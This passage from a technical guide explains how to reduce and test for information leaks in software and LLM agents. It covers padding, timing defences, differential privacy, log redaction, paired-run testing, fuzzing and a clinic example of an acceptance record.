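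The trained agent still has the secret and was tested only against particular observers, so these figures don't guarantee that the secret is safe. He and colleagues also trained each version only once. Training is worth considering where an agent needs a customer's whole message to do its job. The clinic's booking agent doesn't need the whole message, because it can order a car without the diagnosis.

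### Permitted fields and separate recipients

A list of permitted fields works only if the program builds the output from those fields and nothing else. *NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) describes an old Linux fault in which the kernel filled in three permitted values and then copied the whole block of memory containing them to the user. The compiler had left four unused bytes between two of the values, which still held whatever the kernel had last stored there. Clearing the whole block before filling it in fixes the fault.

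The list doesn't help with permitted fields that depend on the secret, as the length of a clinic visit does. The clinic could keep the length from the drivers by dividing the information between them. One driver takes the patient there and knows only the arrival time, and another brings the patient home and knows only the departure time. Neither can work out the length of the visit unless they talk to each other. The transport firm's dispatcher sees both times, so the dispatcher can still work it out.

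Chrome's partitioned link history and separate model caches apply the same idea to stored data. A tester can check the separation by trying to cross it. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) includes such a check for agents, which tests whether one user can reach another user's memory.

### Constant times and sizes

Suppose 80% of a server's replies take 5 milliseconds and 20% take 50, depending on the secret. The average is

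0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 milliseconds.

Holding every reply until 50 milliseconds have passed removes the timing difference but raises the average response time to 50 milliseconds. Most users wait ten times as long as before. If the server fills the extra time with dummy work, it can handle fewer than a third as many requests.

The guarantee fails if a reply ever takes longer than 50 milliseconds. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes a remedy called predictive mitigation. The server predicts how long a query will take and holds faster replies until that time has passed. When a query overruns, the server raises the prediction for later ones. An observer can notice each increase, but increases are rare if the first prediction was high.

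Another approach is to release output only at fixed intervals. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) describes a cloud system that does this for whole virtual machines, which adds a delay of two to three intervals. Timing then reveals at most one bit per interval. With one-millisecond intervals, however, a malicious program could still send up to 1,000 bits a second. A machine with several input and output devices can leak more if the operator gives them different intervals.

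### Ranges

If a message can have any of 1,000 lengths, its length can reveal at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Padding each message to the top of one of ten equal length ranges reduces this to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If all lengths are equally common, this adds about 50 characters to the average message, compared with about 500 for padding every message to the maximum length.

The limit of 3.3 bits applies to one observation. An observer who can add text to the message can find out how many extra characters push it into the next range. With ranges of 100 characters, seven more messages are enough to find the exact original length. A service should therefore keep text that outsiders control out of any message whose length must stay secret.

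Ranges can also reveal more when the observer knows the program's public input. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) gives an example in which a defence rounded every running time to one of two values. An observer who knew the input and watched how the time changed with it could sort the secrets into seven groups, compared with two for an observer who didn't know the input. (The paper gives the number as seven but lists eight groups.) With predictive mitigation, the same observer could distinguish four groups instead of the original ten, and the program took 39.9% longer.

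### Noise and differential privacy

Noise is weaker than rounding against a patient observer, because averaging removes it. Differential privacy adds noise with a stated bound. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. A method has differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible results,

P(result in S, from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, from D′).

A small ε means one record can hardly change the result. To publish the weekly number of dialysis trips, the clinic could add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. One trip changes the total by 1, so the noise needs an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, a passenger's trip can change the odds by a factor of at most 1.11, so a neighbour who thought it 50% likely that this passenger had dialysis could become at most 52.5% sure. The average error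 is 10 trips, which makes a weekly total of 15 almost useless but would hardly affect a national total of 100,000.

That calculation treats the passengers as unrelated. Suppose ten relatives use the clinic and, because of an inherited disease, either all of them have dialysis or none do. The total then changes by 10 and the odds by a factor of up to e^1, or 2.7, so a suspicion of 50% can rise to 73%. The clinic could restore the original limit by adding ten times as much noise, which would bring the average error to 100 trips. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) cites several methods that adjust the noise to the correlation in this way.

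Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala drew attention to this problem in 2011, when they disputed the popular claim that differential privacy needs no assumptions about how the data arose. In 2012 they wrote that it assumes independent records. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) disputes this description. The formula limits the effect of changing one record, whether or not the records are related, but this does not guarantee that nobody can learn much about the person. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) makes the same distinction. Differential privacy measures the privacy someone loses by contributing their own data and, by design, excludes what other people's data reveal about them.

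The second description seems more accurate, but Kifer and Machanavajjhala's warning matters more when judging a redaction. The clinic wants to keep a passenger's condition secret, and a relative's record can reveal it even if the passenger's own record is missing. Correlation doesn't always push the leak above the stated bound, ε, though. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) shows that the leak about one record can exceed ε only if records are correlated, and that it can be well below ε when the data are very unpredictable.

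The parameters also add up over repeated releases. Fifty weekly totals with ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of up to 5, which allows the odds to change by a factor of almost 150. A buyer of privacy software should therefore ask what ε covers. NIST, the American standards agency, published guidelines in March 2025 to help organisations assess vendors' claims, and gives the example of a promise that software will make re-identification impossible. Even correct noise protects only the published number. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* warns that the time a query takes can still reveal what the data contain.

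### Limits on repeated queries

If one reply gives an observer an advantage of at most *a*, and the random variation in each reply is independent, *n* replies give at most

*n* × *a*.

If each reply gives an observer an advantage of 0.01, a limit of ten replies keeps the total at or below 0.10. The limit doesn't help if one reply reveals the secret outright, or if an observer can open ten accounts. If the service adds noise to an answer, it can store the noisy answer and return it whenever someone repeats the question, so that averaging doesn't help. Observers can get round this by rewording the question, unless the service recognises that it is the same question.

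### Redaction and audit

An investigator may need the details that a redaction removes. The clinic can keep an unredacted log that very few people may read, or it can remove secrets before writing to the log.

The reason to keep the full log is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. If a patient complains that an agent read the wrong record, a log with blank arguments and results may not show whether it did. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a test of what agents acquire as well as what they disclose, records the name, arguments and result of every tool call for this reason. The test for leaks described below also needs complete records.

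The argument for redacting a log as it is written is that nobody can steal, subpoena or accidentally publish a value that was never stored. Access rules protect a log only where they apply, and logs often end up in backups, support tickets and suppliers' systems. Programmers also don't always know what they are logging. Blackwell and colleagues describe a function in the Linux program NetworkManager that was meant to erase network passwords from memory. It wrote each password to the log in plain text just before erasing it, probably because somebody had left a debugging line in the code.

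It is clearly better to redact passwords and keys when writing the log, because an investigator needs to know which key somebody used but rarely needs the key itself. A random reference number for each key is enough. For conversations, there is a stronger case for keeping the full log, since a disputed answer may make no sense without the question. The clinic could keep full conversations in a separate store for 30 days, record everyone who opens them, and give ordinary support staff a log with only selected facts.

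A reference number computed from the secret alone can reveal it. If the log replaces each diagnosis with a standard hash, anyone can hash the names of the clinic's eight conditions and see which one matches. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this, but patients with the same condition still get the same code, so anyone who knows one patient's diagnosis can work out which other patients share it. Using a new random number for each entry avoids both problems.

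### Running the system in pairs

To test a remedy, run the system twice with only the secret changed and see whether anyone can tell the runs apart:

1. Choose two values of the secret and keep everything else the same, including the request, the clock, the stored data and, where possible, the random seed. It helps to compare the secret with an ordinary value as well as with another sensitive one, as He and colleagues did.
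2. Run the two versions in random order, and restore the starting state before each run. Otherwise the first run may fill a cache and make the second one faster.
3. Record every field that the observer could see, including sizes, times, errors and missing replies.
4. Compare the fields one at a time. If a field varies even when the secret stays the same, train a classifier on some of the pairs and score it on the others.
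5. Give the classifier all the fields together and repeat the test.

Some pairs of runs should use the same secret. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) uses a similar control for tests of attacks on agents. It repeats a test, changing only the hash seed, a number that can affect details such as the order in which a program handles stored items. If the verdict changes, neither the attack nor the defence can be the cause. In a leak test, the secret is a plausible cause only if runs differ more often in pairs with different secrets than in pairs with the same secret.

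The paper also separately reports cases that give a result in one run but fail in the other. A tester looking for leaks should keep these failures, because an observer may be able to see them too.

The results from He and colleagues show why step 5 matters. One existing defence, PA-DR, trains an agent to hide private facts from an observer who reads only its search queries. In the shopping experiment, the queries revealed nothing, so the training had little to correct, but an observer who also read the agent's messages to the shop's assistant had an advantage of 0.86.

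A search for private facts in the messages would also have missed much of the leak. The undefended agent often replaced a fact with a vaguer phrase, such as "retired with financial difficulties" for the customer with the collapsed pension fund. The observer still had an advantage of 0.67 in the pairs that another language model had checked for sensitive details and passed as clean.

The measured leak also depends on the classifier. For the same undefended agent, one language model acting as the observer had an advantage of 0.81, while a larger one had only 0.54. A tester should try several classifiers and report the highest advantage as a lower bound on the leak.

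### How many pairs to run

A classifier that is right 55% of the time on balanced pairs has an advantage of 0.10. A score of 55% on 100 test runs could easily be luck, because the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points. With 400 runs the margin is about five points, so the same score barely rules out guessing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55%, the tester needs nearly 800 test runs, not counting those used for training.

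A small advantage can become serious when an observer combines many replies. If the advantage is 0.10 per reply, an observer who takes the majority of the classifier's verdicts on 101 independent replies will be right about 84% of the time, an advantage of 0.69. The test should therefore include as many replies as a real observer could collect. An agent's replies may not be independent, so it is better to measure the combined advantage than to calculate it. For the agent that He and colleagues trained, the measured advantage rose only from 0.045 after one session to 0.094 after eight.

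Where the fields don't vary by chance, a tester can count the pairs that differ. Finding none doesn't prove that none exist. If a fraction *p* of all pairs differ, the chance of seeing no difference in 300 independent pairs is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. A tester who finds no difference in 300 pairs can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of all pairs differ. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, give the rule of three, which puts this upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without an event. Lowering the limit to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 pairs with no difference.

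The limit covers only inputs like those in the sample, but an attacker can choose a rare input that reveals the secret. For example, the timing flaw in OpenSSH became much easier to see with a password of 10 kilobytes, which a random sample of ordinary passwords would never include.

The limit is also an average over the secrets tested. The clinic's eight conditions form 28 pairs, so 300 runs spread evenly over them would give about 11 for each. Seeing no difference in 11 runs rules out only rates above about 24%. Comparing each of seven conditions with the eighth, 300 times each, is more efficient, because if they all produce the same output as the eighth, they also produce the same output as one another.

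### Automatic searches for leaks

A *fuzzer* tests software by generating many unusual inputs. NIFuzz, a fuzzer built by Blackwell and colleagues, searches for violations of noninterference. It keeps the public part of an input fixed, changes the secret part and checks whether the output changes. It also changes both parts together, because some code runs only for particular combinations. For instance, a program might leak only if the secret is 1 and the public input is at least 3.

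When NIFuzz finds a leak, it tries more secrets and counts the different outputs. If it finds N different outputs for one public input, the leak can be at least log₂ N bits. The true figure may be much larger. In NetworkManager, the best run found 738,645 different outputs, or 19.5 bits, but the program could leak 320 bits. A second method, which flips single bits of the secret and looks for matching changes in the output, gave estimates of 107 to 135 bits.

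Blackwell and colleagues ran the tool ten times, for 12 hours each, on each of 14 programs with known leaks, including eight publicly catalogued flaws. The ten runs together found all the leaks, but the lowest result for Heartbleed, a famous leak in OpenSSL, was zero, so at least one run missed it completely. A single clean run of a fuzzer is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe.

### Testing times

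NIFuzz doesn't measure running time, which needs a different test because two measurements are rarely identical. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole spread of times for two kinds of input, from fastest to slowest. The tester first sets a threshold below which a difference is too small to matter, because a large enough sample will reveal some difference between almost any two programs.

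The choice of threshold depends on how small a timing difference the tester thinks an attacker can detect. Dunsche and colleagues cite one estimate that attackers on a local network can exploit differences of 100 nanoseconds or more, and another that they can detect a single processor cycle. An encryption program with a leak of about 20 cycles passed their test under the first estimate and failed it under the second.

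Their method also accounts for measurements that affect one another, for example through a cache. An earlier tool had reported a leak in Mbed TLS that the researchers could not find in the code. The measurements were strongly related, which can make random variation look like a real difference. The new test found no leak in the same data.

The method also estimates how many measurements a tester will need, based on a small first sample. These estimates tend to be too low. The researchers calculated that 785 measurements would give a 90% chance of detecting the 20-cycle leak, but that number detected it only 69% of the time. When they planned for a smaller leak of 15 cycles, the estimate rose to 1,826 measurements, which detected the 20-cycle leak 92% of the time. It is therefore safer to plan for a leak somewhat smaller than the one that matters.

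The distance from the server can matter even more. Dunsche and colleagues built a log-in page that hashed a password only if the account existed. They needed about 1,200 measurements to detect the difference over a local network and 7,000 over the internet, and they estimated that they would need almost 400,000 from another continent. A tester should measure as close to the server as the nearest realistic attacker could get. A result of "no violation" means that the test found no difference above the threshold for the two kinds of input tested, and it is weak evidence if the sample was too small.

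### Markers, errors and retesting

A marker is a unique made-up value that the tester plants in place of a secret. If each record and each storage place has its own marker, a match in the output shows where the leak began. Alpay and Alpay ran a control without the marker alongside every test, to make sure the model didn't produce it by chance. They stress that finding no marker doesn't prove safety, because a model can paraphrase the information around it. Searching for markers, like any text search, finds only copies, so paired runs are still necessary.

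Recording what enters the computation also helps. Huang and colleagues distinguish the private items an agent takes into its working data from those an observer can recover. If the clinic's booking agent receives a diagnosis, the attempt to keep it out has already failed, even if no marker appears in that day's output.

Error paths need deliberate tests because ordinary requests rarely reach them. The tester can send empty, very long or oddly formatted inputs, disconnect a tool halfway through a task, or make a look-up fail, and run each case with both secrets. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) describes a weaker rule, which lets an observer learn that an event happened but nothing more from its content, and a stricter one, under which even the occurrence of the next event reveals nothing. A program breaks the stricter rule if it hangs or stops for some secrets and continues for others,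 so the tester should set a time limit and record "no reply" as a result.

Any change to the code, the model, the hardware or the list of observers can bring a leak back. For example, a cleanup that was not meant to change anything exposed Linux's kernel addresses again. Developers can run a short set of paired tests automatically with every change and a longer set before each release. Dunsche and colleagues suggest using their timing test this way, with the threshold set so that a known, accepted leak doesn't raise an alarm every time.

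### The acceptance record

Few systems will pass every test, so somebody has to decide which leaks to accept. That person should be responsible for the secret and not only for the software, because the patients bear the harm if the decision is wrong. A written record also lets a later tester see whether the reasons still hold. For the clinic's list of lifts, with separate drivers for the two journeys, it might look like this:

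| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Secret | The patient's condition |
| Observer | A driver who takes the patient to the clinic and never collects them. The dispatcher has a separate record. |
| Fields | Department door, arrival time, file size, time the list is sent, error messages |
| Measured leakage | Door: 2 bits, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 12.5% to 50%. All other fields together: no difference in 300 pairs of runs for each department. |
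| Accepted residue | The department, and a difference in up to about 1% of pairs for bookings like those tested |
| Accepted by | The medical director's name, the date and the version of the software tested |
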